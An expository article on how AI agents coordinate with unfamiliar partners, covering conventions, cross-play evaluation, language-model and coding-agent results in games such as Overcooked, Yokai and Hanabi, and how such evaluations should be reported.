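The philosopher David Lewis used Schelling's idea to explain conventions in *Convention* (1969). As Fukushima and Puphal summarise it, a convention in this sense is a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives. Slightly simplified, Lewis's account requires a population whose members face the same coordination problem repeatedly, and common knowledge among them that

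- almost everyone follows the regularity;
- almost everyone expects the others to follow it;
- almost everyone prefers to follow it as long as the others do;
- they would have preferred to follow some other regularity if the others had followed that one.

Driving on the right in France meets these conditions, as does driving on the left in Britain. Two agents from the same training run meet them only partly. Their behaviour is regular and a different regularity would have worked, but an agent can learn to play 0 without representing its partner's expectations. Machine-learning researchers usually use "convention" to mean the behaviour alone.

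According to Lewis, people can come to expect the same regularity in behavior because they agreed on it, because it stands out, or because it worked before. The first two require people to have something in common before play begins.

### Partners with different backgrounds

When Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York, the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Terminal. The respondents were from New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from there arrive at that station. Someone who had always flown to the city might have thought of another place.

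In Hayler and colleagues' version of the cat-and-dog guessing game, Alice can signal to Bob by switching a light on or off. She can also remove a wall to show him the animal, which reduces the reward by 5. The reward is still 10 for a correct guess and −10 for a wrong one. Many of the programs that language models wrote for this game relied on alphabetical order, which Hayler and colleagues point out can change with the language. In German, for example, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

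Suppose the light can be blue or red, and each agent pairs the alphabetically first colour with the alphabetically first animal. An agent that reads the game in English takes blue to mean cat. One that reads it in German takes blue to mean dog, because *blau* comes before *rot* and *Hund* comes before *Katze*. Together they lose 10 points every time, although both follow the same rule. With a light that is on or off, they would happen to succeed, because German reverses the order of the signals as well as the animals (*an*, "on", comes before *aus*, "off"). Neither agent could tell from its own description of the game whether their pairings would match.

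Here, each language group could have a convention in Lewis's sense, but the mixed pair does not come from a single population with common expectations. If Alice assigns probability x to Bob sharing her code, the expected reward for signaling is 10x − 10(1 − x), or 20x − 10. The reward for removing the wall is 5, so she should signal only if x is above 75%.

### Repeated play without common labels

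Precedent, Lewis's third source of expectations, needs less shared background because the partners produce it themselves. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies players who repeatedly face the same coordination game, are uncertain how their partners will respond to its multiple equilibria, and have no common labels for their actions. *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) explains that without common labels, a player must treat actions alike until the history of play distinguishes them, and players in indistinguishable positions must use the same strategy.

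With two actions, both players begin by choosing at random. If they fail to match, each can distinguish the action it just played from the one it didn't, but this does not improve their chance of matching on the next try. They miss again if both repeat or both switch, so they match only if exactly one switches. If each switches with probability r, this happens with probability 2r(1 − r), which is at most ½. The best they can do is therefore to toss a coin again, setting r = ½.

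Each round produces a match with probability ½, so the expected number of rounds up to and including the first match is

1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + … = 2.

Once the players match, they can repeat those actions and match in every later round. If a match is worth 1 and the discount factor is δ, the average discounted return v satisfies v = ½ + ½δv, which gives v = 1/(2 − δ). This is ½ when only the first round counts (δ = 0) and about 0.91 when δ = 0.9.

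A third action makes coordination faster if each player can see which action the other took. The players match in the first round with probability ⅓. If they don't, exactly one action is still unused, and both can pick it in the second round. The expected number of rounds falls from 2 with two actions to 5/3 with three. Haller and Crawford also analyse games in which players sometimes choose a dominated action early to try to set a useful precedent.

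As in the two-stage lever game, repeating is only one way to continue after a match. The players could also alternate between the two matching outcomes forever and earn just as much. If one repeats and the other alternates, they match in every second round, no more often than if they kept tossing coins. Goyal and Janssen conclude that players need a higher-level convention for how to use precedent. They add that rationality does not guarantee even a first match, because A can keep playing one action and B the other, each expecting the partner to switch next time.

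The objection is correct, but repeated play still greatly reduces what the partners must share. The single rule "randomise until you match, then repeat" works for all games of this kind, so they no longer need a separate convention for each one. Most people would probably also find repeating more natural than alternating, though this makes repeating a focal point, which again depends partly on a common background.

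Precedent is harder to use when rewards are noisy. In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey model two players who look for compatible platforms when success is uncertain and switching is costly. The players stay while they are confident enough that they are compatible, and otherwise switch at random. They switch more often if compatible players usually succeed, because a failure is then stronger evidence of a mismatch. If players start 50% confident, one failure lowers their confidence to 17% when compatible players succeed 80% of the time, but only to 33% when compatible players succeed half the time.

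### Training agents to find a partner's convention

An agent can also prepare for this kind of learning by practising with many partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a 16-round signalling game in which Alice sees one of four numbers and sends one of four signals. Bob guesses the number and then learns what it was. There are 24 one-to-one codes, so Bob has to work out which one this Alice uses.

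A single Bob trained with a large pool of Alices tended to learn one compromise policy that hardly adapted to its partner. Ni and colleagues instead group the Alices by how well they do in cross-play and train a specialist Bob for each group. During play, a network infers the partner's intentions and selects the matching specialist. This method did about as well as the single Bob when the pool was small, and better as the pool grew.

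In such methods, the agent follows whatever convention its partner already has. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, consider partners who can adapt too. They define a convention as a set of policies that earn a high return when paired with each other. An adaptive policy may belong to several of these sets, much as a bilingual person can talk to speakers of either language.

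Their training scheme has three levels:

1. Many agents train in self-play, and each ends up with one fixed convention. The algorithm sorts them into conventions by their cross-play returns.
2. Each second-level agent trains with partners from a random subset of the conventions. It learns to adapt to more than one convention, but never to all of them.
3. The final agent trains with partners from both levels, without being told which kind it has met.

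The final agent therefore has to test what its partner can do, then either steer it towards a better convention or accept its partner's. Sriraman and colleagues tested this on three tasks: a matrix game repeated for twenty rounds, a game in which two agents must meet at one of six landmarks, and Task-Relay, in which they build an object together in one of five ways. The table gives normalised returns, averaged over five runs, for the version that groups agents by spectral clustering. Each cell also includes the best result from seven alternatives.

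| Test | Fixed partners: best rival | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best rival | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matrix game, equal payoffs** | 95.6 | 94.4 | 72.0 | 85.5 |
| **Landmarks, equal payoffs** | 97.5 | 91.1 | 94.4 | 93.5 |
| **Task-Relay, equal payoffs** | 90.0 | 83.1 | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| **Matrix game, unequal payoffs** | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
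| **Landmarks, unequal payoffs** | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| **Task-Relay, unequal payoffs** | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

ConventionPlay helps most when partners adapt and some conventions are worth more than others. With a partner fixed on the worst convention of the matrix game, most competing agents adopted that convention within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay agents tried alternatives for three to six rounds. When all conventions are equally good, steering a partner toward a different one gains nothing, and ConventionPlay clearly beat the best competing method only in the matrix game with adaptive partners.

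In Task-Relay, adaptability alone is not enough, even among equal optima. With adaptive partners and equal payoffs, five of ConventionPlay's seven rivals scored below 20. Sriraman and colleagues attribute such failures to a deadlock in which each agent waits for the other to commit. Some of ConventionPlay's advantage may come from the tests, because the adaptive partners in the table were sampled by the same procedure as those it trained with. But it also did best with hand-written adaptive partners when payoffs were unequal.

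### Joint attention

People who want to pick the same object can look at it and follow each other's gaze. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* presents a method called MATE that gives agents something similar. Each agent's network produces an attention map of how much weight the network puts on each part of the image, and the agent's partner receives this map one step later. An extra loss trains each agent to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next. The agents also train with Other-Play's random relabelling, so they cannot agree in advance on a colour or position.

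The simplest test has five interchangeable cards. The agents have seven steps to look at them and then choose privately, earning 1 if they pick the same card. Other-Play stayed at the chance level of 20%, because once the labels are gone it has no basis for choosing one card over another. Agents trained with ordinary self-play always matched their training partners but matched other partners only at the chance rate. MATE agents matched 87% of the time in self-play and 82% in cross-play, averaged over 48 runs. When the researchers removed the relabelling, the partner's attention map or the extra loss, the cross-play match rate fell to chance.

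Suppose two agents used Haller and Crawford's approach and could see each other point at a card in each of the seven steps. After a first mismatch, they would choose at random between the two cards they had pointed at until they matched. They would end up picking the same card about 99% of the time. MATE has to learn its procedure from experience, so its main notable result is that the procedure carries over to partners from other runs.

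In a foraging task where two agents must collect apples together, MATE averaged 0.45 in cross-play, compared with 0.23 for ordinary self-play. On the Demo Cook Simple layout of Overcooked V2, it averaged 132 in cross-play, compared with 117 for Other-Play and 125 for high-entropy training. Its lead over high-entropy training is well within that result's standard error of 14. The attention map is also a communication channel, and both partners need it. Its meaning is less arbitrary than a light's or a hint's, because attending to a card refers to that card.

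### Language models as strangers

Language models already have a lot of common knowledge, which could in principle replace joint training, but Hayler and colleagues found that models up to early 2026 used it badly. They tested "text agents", which choose each action from a description of the game, and "code agents", which write a complete joint policy at once. They explained cross-play in the prompts and told the agents to maximise it. The two text agents that played all nine small games, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, failed often in seven of them.

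In the cat-and-dog game, pairs of different text agents averaged well below the 5 points they could have secured by removing the wall. In one failed episode, Gemini 3 Pro described any code as arbitrary but still used "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2 interpreted "on" as dog and called this the natural convention. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall when playing Alice and bailed out when playing Bob with only a signal to go on.

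Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without being told this, but only about 5% of the time when told. Otherwise it turned the light on whichever animal it saw, so the light carried no information about the animal. The model behaved as if it and its copy shared a code.

Hayler and colleagues then gave all agents the same written principle: avoid any signalling code or division of roles that could be replaced with an equivalent one. The agents now consistently removed the wall. The instruction lowered the failure rate of text agents in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It hurt performance in games where the agents had time to form a convention during play, because they kept choosing the safe option instead.

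Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli showed in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025) that language models can form conventions through interaction. Random pairs from a group of agents each picked a name from a list and were rewarded if they picked the same one. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet the group came to share one name. Groups could also favour particular names even when individual agents showed no preference at the start. Such a bias would help strangers from two groups of the same model coordinate, but not strangers whose groups favour different names.

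### Coding agents that write for unknown partners

Chirra and colleagues revisited the negative result in November 2026 with newer models and a different procedure. Their coding agents worked as follows:

1. Each run started in a fresh workspace with the rules of the game and a policy template, but no internet access, no source code for the simulator and no information from other runs.
2. The instructions told the agent to maximise the return with independently written partners and to avoid private conventions. Each run received a differently worded version.
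3. For up to two hours, the agent wrote policies, tested them in self-play only, revised them and recorded its reasons.
4. The agent submitted the policy that it judged most likely to do well in cross-play. That program then played without any further help from the language model.

The researchers produced six policies per model and played 1,024 games for each pairing. The table compares the two strongest models with the best cross-play score the paper lists for any earlier method.

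| Task | Best earlier cross-play | GPT-6 Astra: self-play | GPT-6 Astra: cross-play | Claude Fable 5.1: self-play | Claude Fable 5.1: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overcooked V2: Demo Cook Simple** | 112 | 198 | 191 | 200 | 196 |
| **Overcooked V2: Demo Cook Wide** | 62 | 213 | 211 | 212 | 203 |
| **Overcooked V2: Grounded Coordination Simple** | 46 | 138 | 137 | 134 | 134 |
| **Overcooked V2: Grounded Coordination Ring** | 83 | 152 | 150 | 158 | 130 |
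| **Overcooked V2: Test-Time Simple** | 7 | 161 | 155 | 174 | 172 |
| **Overcooked V2: Test-Time Wide** | 23 | 214 | 177 | 231 | 218 |
| **Yokai: 9 cards, perfect memory** | 4.8 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| **Yokai: 9 cards, imperfect memory** | 0.3 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| **Yokai: 16 cards, perfect memory** | 0.0 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

Both models beat every earlier method on every task. In Yokai with imperfect memory, they also scored above the human pairs' average of 5.7 over 25 games. Some gaps remain between self-play and cross-play scores. For example, Claude Opus 5 averaged 209 in self-play and 120 in cross-play on Test-Time Wide.

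The programs combine several of the approaches described so far. In the Grounded Coordination layouts, the agent that knows the recipe can press a button that displays it, so the agents need no code. The Test-Time layouts have no such button, so the programs learn during play. In one program by GPT-6 Astra, the agent that knows the recipe places a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient the cook adds. It keeps the markers that worked and tries another if the cook does nothing. The cook treats a marker that changes after cooking has begun as a correction. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a cook that weighs 17 possible explanations of its partner's signals, including that they mean nothing. Because the two roles are different, these agents avoid the difficulty of Haller and Crawford's identical players, who may both switch at once.

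Programs by different models also worked together. In every Overcooked V2 and Yokai setting tested, pairs from different models scored higher than pairs of separate runs of the best earlier method, and GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 was the best combination. In cross-play on two new kitchen layouts, the programs of four models averaged 45 to 69 on the first and 59 to 77 on the second, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play training. Ordinary training still scored higher in self-play on the first layout, with 90 against at most 76 for the programs.

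The improvement over Hayler and colleagues' results comes partly from better models and partly from revision. When GPT-6 Astra wrote a policy in a single step, as in the older study, it already beat the strongest earlier reinforcement-learning method in nine of ten environments. Revising the policy after testing improved cross-play for all three models in all ten environments. However, Chirra and colleagues did not repeat the older study's games, and newer models do not always do better in them. As a text agent in the cat-and-dog game, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, although Sol's programs were among the best on Overcooked V2.

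### Conventions in writing

Serious Hanabi players usually learn a convention rather than leaving it to chance. The H-Group, a community of players, publishes conventions under which, for example, the next card a player discards is the oldest one that no hint has touched. A hint of "5" on that card means "keep this", while many other hints mean "play this".

Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents a written description of the first level of these conventions. They tested the agents' programs by pairing them with each other, with bots trained on human games, and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the same conventions and averages 21.05 points when playing with a copy of itself.

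| Two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| **GPT-6 Astra, written conventions** | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1, written conventions** | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| **Hybrid with GPT-6 Astra** | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
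| **Hybrid with Claude Fable 5.1** | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The text raised scores with the Will-Hanabi bot by five to eight points. It slightly lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score with the bots trained on human games, which may not follow the same rules. Weaker models benefited less from the text. With it, programs by Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did better with the Will-Hanabi bot but worse in cross-play, and GPT-5.6 Luna's cross-play score fell from 13.19 to 0.93.

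The agents' use of a move called the finesse shows that they used the written conventions. In a finesse, a hint to one player leads the next player to play a connecting card first. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs completed this move in 32% of the available cases with the conventions and never without them.

The programs still scored lower in self-play than neural networks do, probably because it is hard to write explicit rules for a long history of hints. The hybrid method therefore trains a neural network by high-entropy self-play and adds a second loss,

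L = L_SP − 0.2 E[log π(a_code | τ)],

where L_SP is the ordinary self-play loss, τ is what the agent has seen and done, and a_code is the action that the written program would take. The second term draws the network towards the program's convention, and self-play improves how well it plays within that convention. The hybrids scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot does with itself. The method has limits in larger games: with five players, the GPT-6 Astra hybrid scored 20.03 with the bot, while the program it had learned from scored 20.91.

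### How much shared pretraining explains

Coding agents start separate runs without contact, but unlike two randomly initialised networks, they already share some knowledge. Chirra and colleagues tested whether the models already knew the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra named none of the six Overcooked V2 layouts correctly and could not explain what makes coordination hard in them. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six but could not reproduce any of them exactly. The models scored 83% to 89% on recalling the H-Group conventions but applied them correctly in only 42% to 75% of worked examples.

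These results make it unlikely that the models simply remembered solutions. But two models could still write compatible programs because they learned from similar texts what a sensible cook would do. This could happen even with models from different companies, since their training data probably overlap. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that common knowledge from pretraining may help, and note that people also rely on a common understanding of what actions mean.

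Shared pretraining is not enough to ensure coordination, because GPT-5.2 failed to coordinate even with a copy of itself, but the Hanabi scores suggest that it may still matter. Without the written conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 19.50 with each other and 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot, whose rules come from a human community. Pretraining may have raised even the lower score, since the model could recall most of the bot's rules. A more direct test would describe the same game to each partner in a different language or with different names for the objects. Chirra and colleagues reworded the instructions between runs without changing their meaning.

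## What counts as success in a cooperative system

The programs that Chirra and colleagues tested earned one score with copies of themselves, another with programs from separate runs, and others with programs by different models and with Hanabi bots. Which score counts as success depends on what the agents are for. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, argued that researchers often leave this purpose unstated, which makes their results hard to compare. They identified five aims:

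- computing equilibria or other properties of a game;
- describing how people, animals or organisations learn;
- finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other;
- controlling a system of cooperating agents;
- designing one agent that earns a high reward among agents of a given kind.

A company that runs a whole fleet of robots wants to control a cooperating system. A company whose robot will work beside other companies' robots is designing one agent for a given population, even if all the robots share a reward. The list may be incomplete, since Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, replied that the field includes problems that game theory can't usefully describe.

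Different measures can rank the same agents in opposite orders. The table applies five measures to the game with a safe third action, where matching on action 1 or action 2 earns a reward of 2, combining actions 1 and 2 earns −2, and action 3 always earns 1. Half of the outsiders play action 1 and half play action 2.

| What training produces | Team return | Equilibrium | Cross-play between runs | Average with outsiders | Worst partner |
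|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 or 2, by chance** | 2 | Yes | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| **Always 1** | 2 | Yes | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Always 3** | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Uniformly random play** | 0.56 | No | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A training program might always settle on 1 because it breaks ties in favour of the first action on its list. Agents from its different runs then get perfect cross-play scores with each other but still average 0 with outsiders.

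### Team return

The highest team return is the right goal for a fleet that one operator builds, deploys and updates as a unit. Shoham and colleagues would judge such a fleet by the value of its joint policy and the resources it needs, such as computation, communication and learning time. If two fleets earn the same return, the operator can choose the one that needs fewer resources to train and run.

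Team return is no longer a sufficient measure of success once the operator updates the fleet in stages. Suppose ten robots work in random pairs on the matching game, and a new software version uses the opposite convention. When five robots have the new version, 25 of the 45 possible pairs mix old and new, so the average return falls from 10 to about 4.4. Each version would still score 10 if tested only with copies of itself. The operator can update all ten robots overnight or test mixed pairs before starting the update.

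### Equilibrium as a consistency condition

Reaching an equilibrium shows that the agents' policies are consistent with each other, but not that their joint policy is good. In the matching game, two agents that toss coins are in equilibrium and earn 5 on average. If each instead plays 0 with probability 90%, they earn 8.2 on average, even though they are not in equilibrium because either could gain by always playing 0.

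Shoham and colleagues see "rarely a role for equilibrium analysis" in cooperative control, because the designer decides what every agent does and no agent is free to deviate. They also point out that even in competitive games, an equilibrium strategy may not win. A player who picks rock, paper and scissors at random breaks even on average against anyone, but the winners of real tournaments try to predict their opponents' moves.

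Checking for an equilibrium is still useful for diagnosis. If one agent could raise the return by changing alone, training has missed a simple improvement; otherwise, any further gain requires several agents to change together. The check also matters when each agent has a different owner, since at an equilibrium no owner can gain by retraining only their own agent.

### Best response to stated partners

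A designer who knows which partners an agent will meet can measure how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy for them. Let w(ρ) be the share of meetings with a partner that follows policy ρ. The shortfall of a policy π is

D(π) = max over π′ of Σ w(ρ)J(π′, ρ) − Σ w(ρ)J(π, ρ).

With the outsiders in the table above, action 3 has a shortfall of 0 and action 1 has a shortfall of 1. But a shortfall of 0 does not guarantee a good result. If half of the partners in the matching game play 0 and half play 1, every policy earns 5 and has no shortfall, so the designer should report the return as well.

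An agent that knew each partner's convention could earn 10 in that game. Ni and colleagues make a similar comparison in their signalling game, using the score of each partner's own training teammate as an upper bound. That score is an upper bound only if the teammate is a best response to the partner. The Will-Hanabi bot, for example, scores higher with Chirra and colleagues' hybrid agents than with a copy of itself, so its score with the copy is not an upper bound.

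Shoham and colleagues describe a stricter standard that Powers and Shoham had proposed for repeated games. A learning agent must earn close to the maximum with every partner in a target set, do well with copies of itself, and earn at least as much with any other partner as it could guarantee itself whatever that partner does.

These requirements can conflict. In a repeated matching game, an agent that copies its partner's last action soon earns 10 per round with any partner that never changes its action. It earns nothing with a partner that switches every round, although choosing by coin toss would guarantee an average of 5. Two copying agents that start with a mismatch swap actions forever and never match.

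### Partners from other runs, programs and methods

Cross-play pairs agents from different training runs, so the designer does not have to list partners by hand. Cross-play between seeds uses runs of the same program with different random starts. It shows whether chance during training leads to incompatible conventions, and it is the right test for an operator who will mix agents from several runs. It cannot detect a convention that the program itself produces in every run.

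Cross-play between implementations is a test that pairs agents from separately written programs for the same method. It suits companies that agree on a method but each write their own code. In August 2026, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues carried out the first systematic test of this kind in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They used the Other-Play method in the card game Yokai and created 22 implementations by varying details such as the network design, the learning-rate schedule and the initial weights. They ran each implementation eight times, which produced 176 joint policies.

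The study included only the 11 implementations with an average self-play score of at least 5. Cross-play averaged 4.89 within an implementation (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 across implementations (4.75 to 4.94), so changing the implementation made almost no difference on average. If the two averages are independent, the intervals are compatible with anything from a gain of 0.25 points to a loss of 0.33, which rules out a large loss but not a small one.

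These results support the usual practice of testing only different seeds, at least for Other-Play in Yokai. Wolski and colleagues tested one environment, one coordination method and one underlying learning algorithm. The same team also wrote all the implementations, and independent teams might interpret a method's description in ways one team would not think of.

Implementation details matter more for high-entropy training in Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues paired agents trained with different entropy coefficients and found them almost perfectly compatible only if both coefficients were high enough and close to each other. Networks without memory needed much higher coefficients than networks with memory. Two companies that agreed only to "use high entropy" could therefore produce incompatible agents.

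Cross-play between algorithms does not assume that designers use the same method. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues call this setting ad hoc teamplay in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). It is the right test for a robot that must work with competitors' products, but the average score depends on which algorithms the researcher includes and how much weight each gets. Chirra and colleagues note that even a varied set of unfamiliar partners may not resemble the partners an agent will meet in practice.

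They also call good cross-play between seeds necessary, though not sufficient, for coordinating with strangers. It is necessary if the strangers were trained with the same method, but not in general. An agent that always lets its partner lead could work well with people and badly with a copy of itself, because each copy would wait for the other.

The gap between self-play and cross-play is a poor measure of success too. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on the Overcooked layout Counter Circuit. One method scored 87 in self-play and 83 in cross-play, a gap of 4 points. The paper's own method, which trains agents with partners that avoid certain states, scored 246 and 168. Its gap was 78 points, but its agents scored about twice as high with unfamiliar partners.

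### Dependent pairings and several modes

Cross-play averages can look more precise than they are. Eight runs of a two-player game give 56 mixed pairings, counting both assignments of roles, but each run appears in 14 of them. Forkel and colleagues explain that the average over all pairings is unbiased, but the usual standard error is biased because it treats the pairings as independent.

Cross-play scores from only a few runs can be misleading, as the matching game shows. Suppose a match is worth 1, a mismatch is worth 0, and each of four runs is equally likely to settle on either action. The true cross-play average is ½, but one time in eight, all four runs settle on the same action. Every pair of agents from different runs then scores 1, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0. With eight runs, the chance that all of them settle on the same action is less than 1%.

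To estimate the error correctly, Forkel and colleagues propose using each run in only one group of partners, so eight runs give four independent pairs. A single independent result for five-player Hanabi takes five runs of more than 100 hours each, and they kept the usual formula for their main Hanabi results partly because of this computing time. An evaluator can still report the average over all pairings, which is at least as precise as the average over separate pairs. The standard error from the separate pairs is a conservative estimate of the error in the reported average.

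Scores can also fall into several clusters, or modes. Forkel and colleagues reported an average of 15.45 for ordinary two-player Hanabi training, with a standard error of 1.89 over 12 pairings. This implies a standard deviation of about 6.5 points between the scores of individual pairs. A reader would learn more from every pair's score than from the average alone.

Wolski and colleagues saw several modes in Yokai as well. In one implementation, three of the eight runs were noticeably weaker than the rest, and 36 of the 56 mixed pairings include at least one of them. They warn that these weak runs could distort an average over all pairings. But pairing each run with just one randomly chosen partner would leave the expected share of affected pairs at 64%. Finding out whether three weak runs in eight is typical would require more runs.

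Wolski and colleagues filtered out half of the implementations for low self-play scores, so their result applies only to programs that already work well in self-play. They had a good reason to filter, since incompetent agents can be equally bad with every partner and so appear perfectly compatible. A company would also probably notice a low self-play score and fix its program before release.

A filter can also remove the best partners. In the game with a safe third action, requiring a self-play return of at least 1.5 would exclude every team that plays that action and keep the teams whose members clash with partners from other teams. Evaluators should therefore report cross-play before and after filtering.

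### When cross-play between seeds misleads

In Hanabi, greatly improving cross-play between agents trained from different seeds did not detectably improve their play with human-like partners. Chirra and colleagues tested four trained teams per method, using bots trained on human games and the Will-Hanabi bot as the human-like partners. The table gives averages with standard errors.

| Training method | Cross-play between seeds | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
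|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary self-play** | 15.63 ± 2.13 | 13.60 ± 1.54 | 3.96 ± 0.48 |
| **High-entropy self-play** | 24.43 ± 0.02 | 11.64 ± 0.09 | 4.41 ± 0.08 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 23.76 ± 0.08 | 19.70 ± 0.16 | 5.19 ± 0.04 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 6** | 24.32 ± 0.00 | 14.92 ± 0.15 | 5.56 ± 0.13 |

High-entropy training raised cross-play by 8.8 points, but the average score with bots trained on human games fell by about 2. That drop is only 1.3 times its standard error, so it may be due to chance. If the standard errors are accurate, a gain of more than about one point with these bots is unlikely. High entropy made agents from different runs play more alike, but nothing in the training pushed them toward the way people play.

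Level 6 off-belief learning had slightly better cross-play than level 4 but scored almost 5 points less with the bots trained on human games, a difference far larger than the standard errors. The extra levels may not be the cause, because the two versions also come from different research groups and use different learning algorithms. Still, anyone who chose among these four methods by cross-play between seeds would pick high-entropy training, which scored lowest with these bots.

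### What bots can show about people

Dizdarević and colleagues built the human-like bots in two steps. They first trained a network to predict players' moves in 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live. Imitation alone copes badly with situations missing from the data, so they then improved the network through self-play while keeping it close to the imitation. The loss in this second step was

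(1 − λ)L + λD,

where L is the ordinary self-play loss, D measures how far the bot's action probabilities have moved from those of the imitation, and λ sets the balance between them.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked whether the bots still played like people by pairing them with the original imitations, testing how well they predicted human moves, and comparing their style with that of recorded games. None of these tests involved a live human partner. The researchers also keep the bots on a server and require other teams to register an experiment before playing 1,000 evaluation games, which makes it harder to tune an agent to the bots' quirks.

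A good score with the bots trained on human games is mainly evidence about one community of players. All the training games follow the H-Group conventions, although players combine and adapt them in different ways. The Will-Hanabi bot uses conventions from the same community, yet the level-4 agents averaged only 5.19 with it, compared with 19.70 with the bots trained on human games. Measured compatibility with human conventions therefore depends heavily on which bot a researcher chooses to stand in for human players.

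Bots that imitate people miss some human reactions. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) warn that a confusing partner may lead people to abandon their usual way of playing or quit. They add that imitations often play worse than the average person they imitate. An agent trained as a best response to an imitation may also learn odd moves that help the imitation but would confuse a person.

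They therefore tested their agent with human Hanabi players. With unknown partners of mixed skill, the agent did better than human experts did. With expert partners, it did better than an agent trained as a best response to a simple imitation of human play. The two experiments used different partners and comparisons, so they do not give a single score for playing with people.

Kang and colleagues report how agents performed with people separately from how they performed with other agents and human-like bots. In their study, 40 participants played 60-second games of Overcooked with agents from several methods, without knowing which method each agent used. Agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents. The researchers also counted collisions per delivery and asked participants to rate how smoothly they had worked together. The game's reward depends only on completed dishes,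 so it does not directly measure collisions or how smooth the teamwork felt.

An agent's return with people is the right measure if its partners will be people, but the result applies only to people who have similar experience to those tested and play under similar conditions. Bots are useful for comparing many methods cheaply before testing with people. Chirra and colleagues caution that their results with bots are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real-world settings.

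### Miscoordination as a risk from advanced AI

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses the same problem in systems that companies might deploy. It distinguishes miscoordination between agents with the same goal from conflict between agents with different goals and collusion between agents that should compete. Under the report's definition, agents miscoordinate to the extent that they fall short of the common optimum.

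This standard is hard for strangers to meet. In the matching game, two strangers with no shared information average 5 at best, which is 5 short of the optimum. In the guessing game, agents that reveal the pet fall 3 points short, even though they can't do better without a shared code. Comparing agents with the best result that their shared information allows would separate avoidable errors from losses caused by having no common convention.

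Hammond and colleagues think agents with a common goal are most likely to arise when one person or company deploys several agents for a task. Agents with separate owners can also have nearly identical goals, as when two self-driving cars from different companies both need to avoid a crash. The team return of either company's cars would not be enough to measure success in this case, because the two companies' cars also have to coordinate with each other.

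To illustrate this, the report describes an experiment with language models that drive. The researchers fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on American rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. A separate model described each road scene to both. Models without this fine-tuning failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the pair with conflicting rules failed in 31. These failure rates are not estimates of how often real cars would clash, since the researchers chose conflicting rules on purpose and the models are now old. But the experiment shows that two models can coordinate much worse after each is correctly trained for a different place.

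Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others, whereas conflict and collusion might get worse. Communication helps less when agents have only a split second to act, when sending messages takes a lot of resources, or when the agents connect the same words to different actions.

Chirra and colleagues' results only partly support this expectation. The more capable models did better with strangers when told to aim for that, but showed a wider gap when told to maximise self-play. Greater ability may therefore not help models work with strangers if developers optimise only for familiar partners. Hammond and colleagues say that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation, and they call for tests of how these systems interact.

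### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should first state who the partners are and how often the agent is expected to meet each kind. "Unseen partners" could mean agents trained with another random seed, another company's program, or people who have never played the game. Separate results for each kind of partner let readers calculate an average for their own setting.

It should also state what the partners agreed on or shared beforehand, such as a training method, a written convention, a random seed or examples of a partner's play. Dizdarević and colleagues, for instance, let participants train on 3,079 published human games. A high score after such preparation measures something different from a high score between agents that share only the rules.

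Readers also need to know which agents can change, and when. Dizdarević and colleagues' bots react to what happens within a game, but their weights stay fixed during testing. A person may learn from one game to the next, and a company may update its robots while others keep the old version. An agent that performs well with a fixed partner might fail when both adapt at once.

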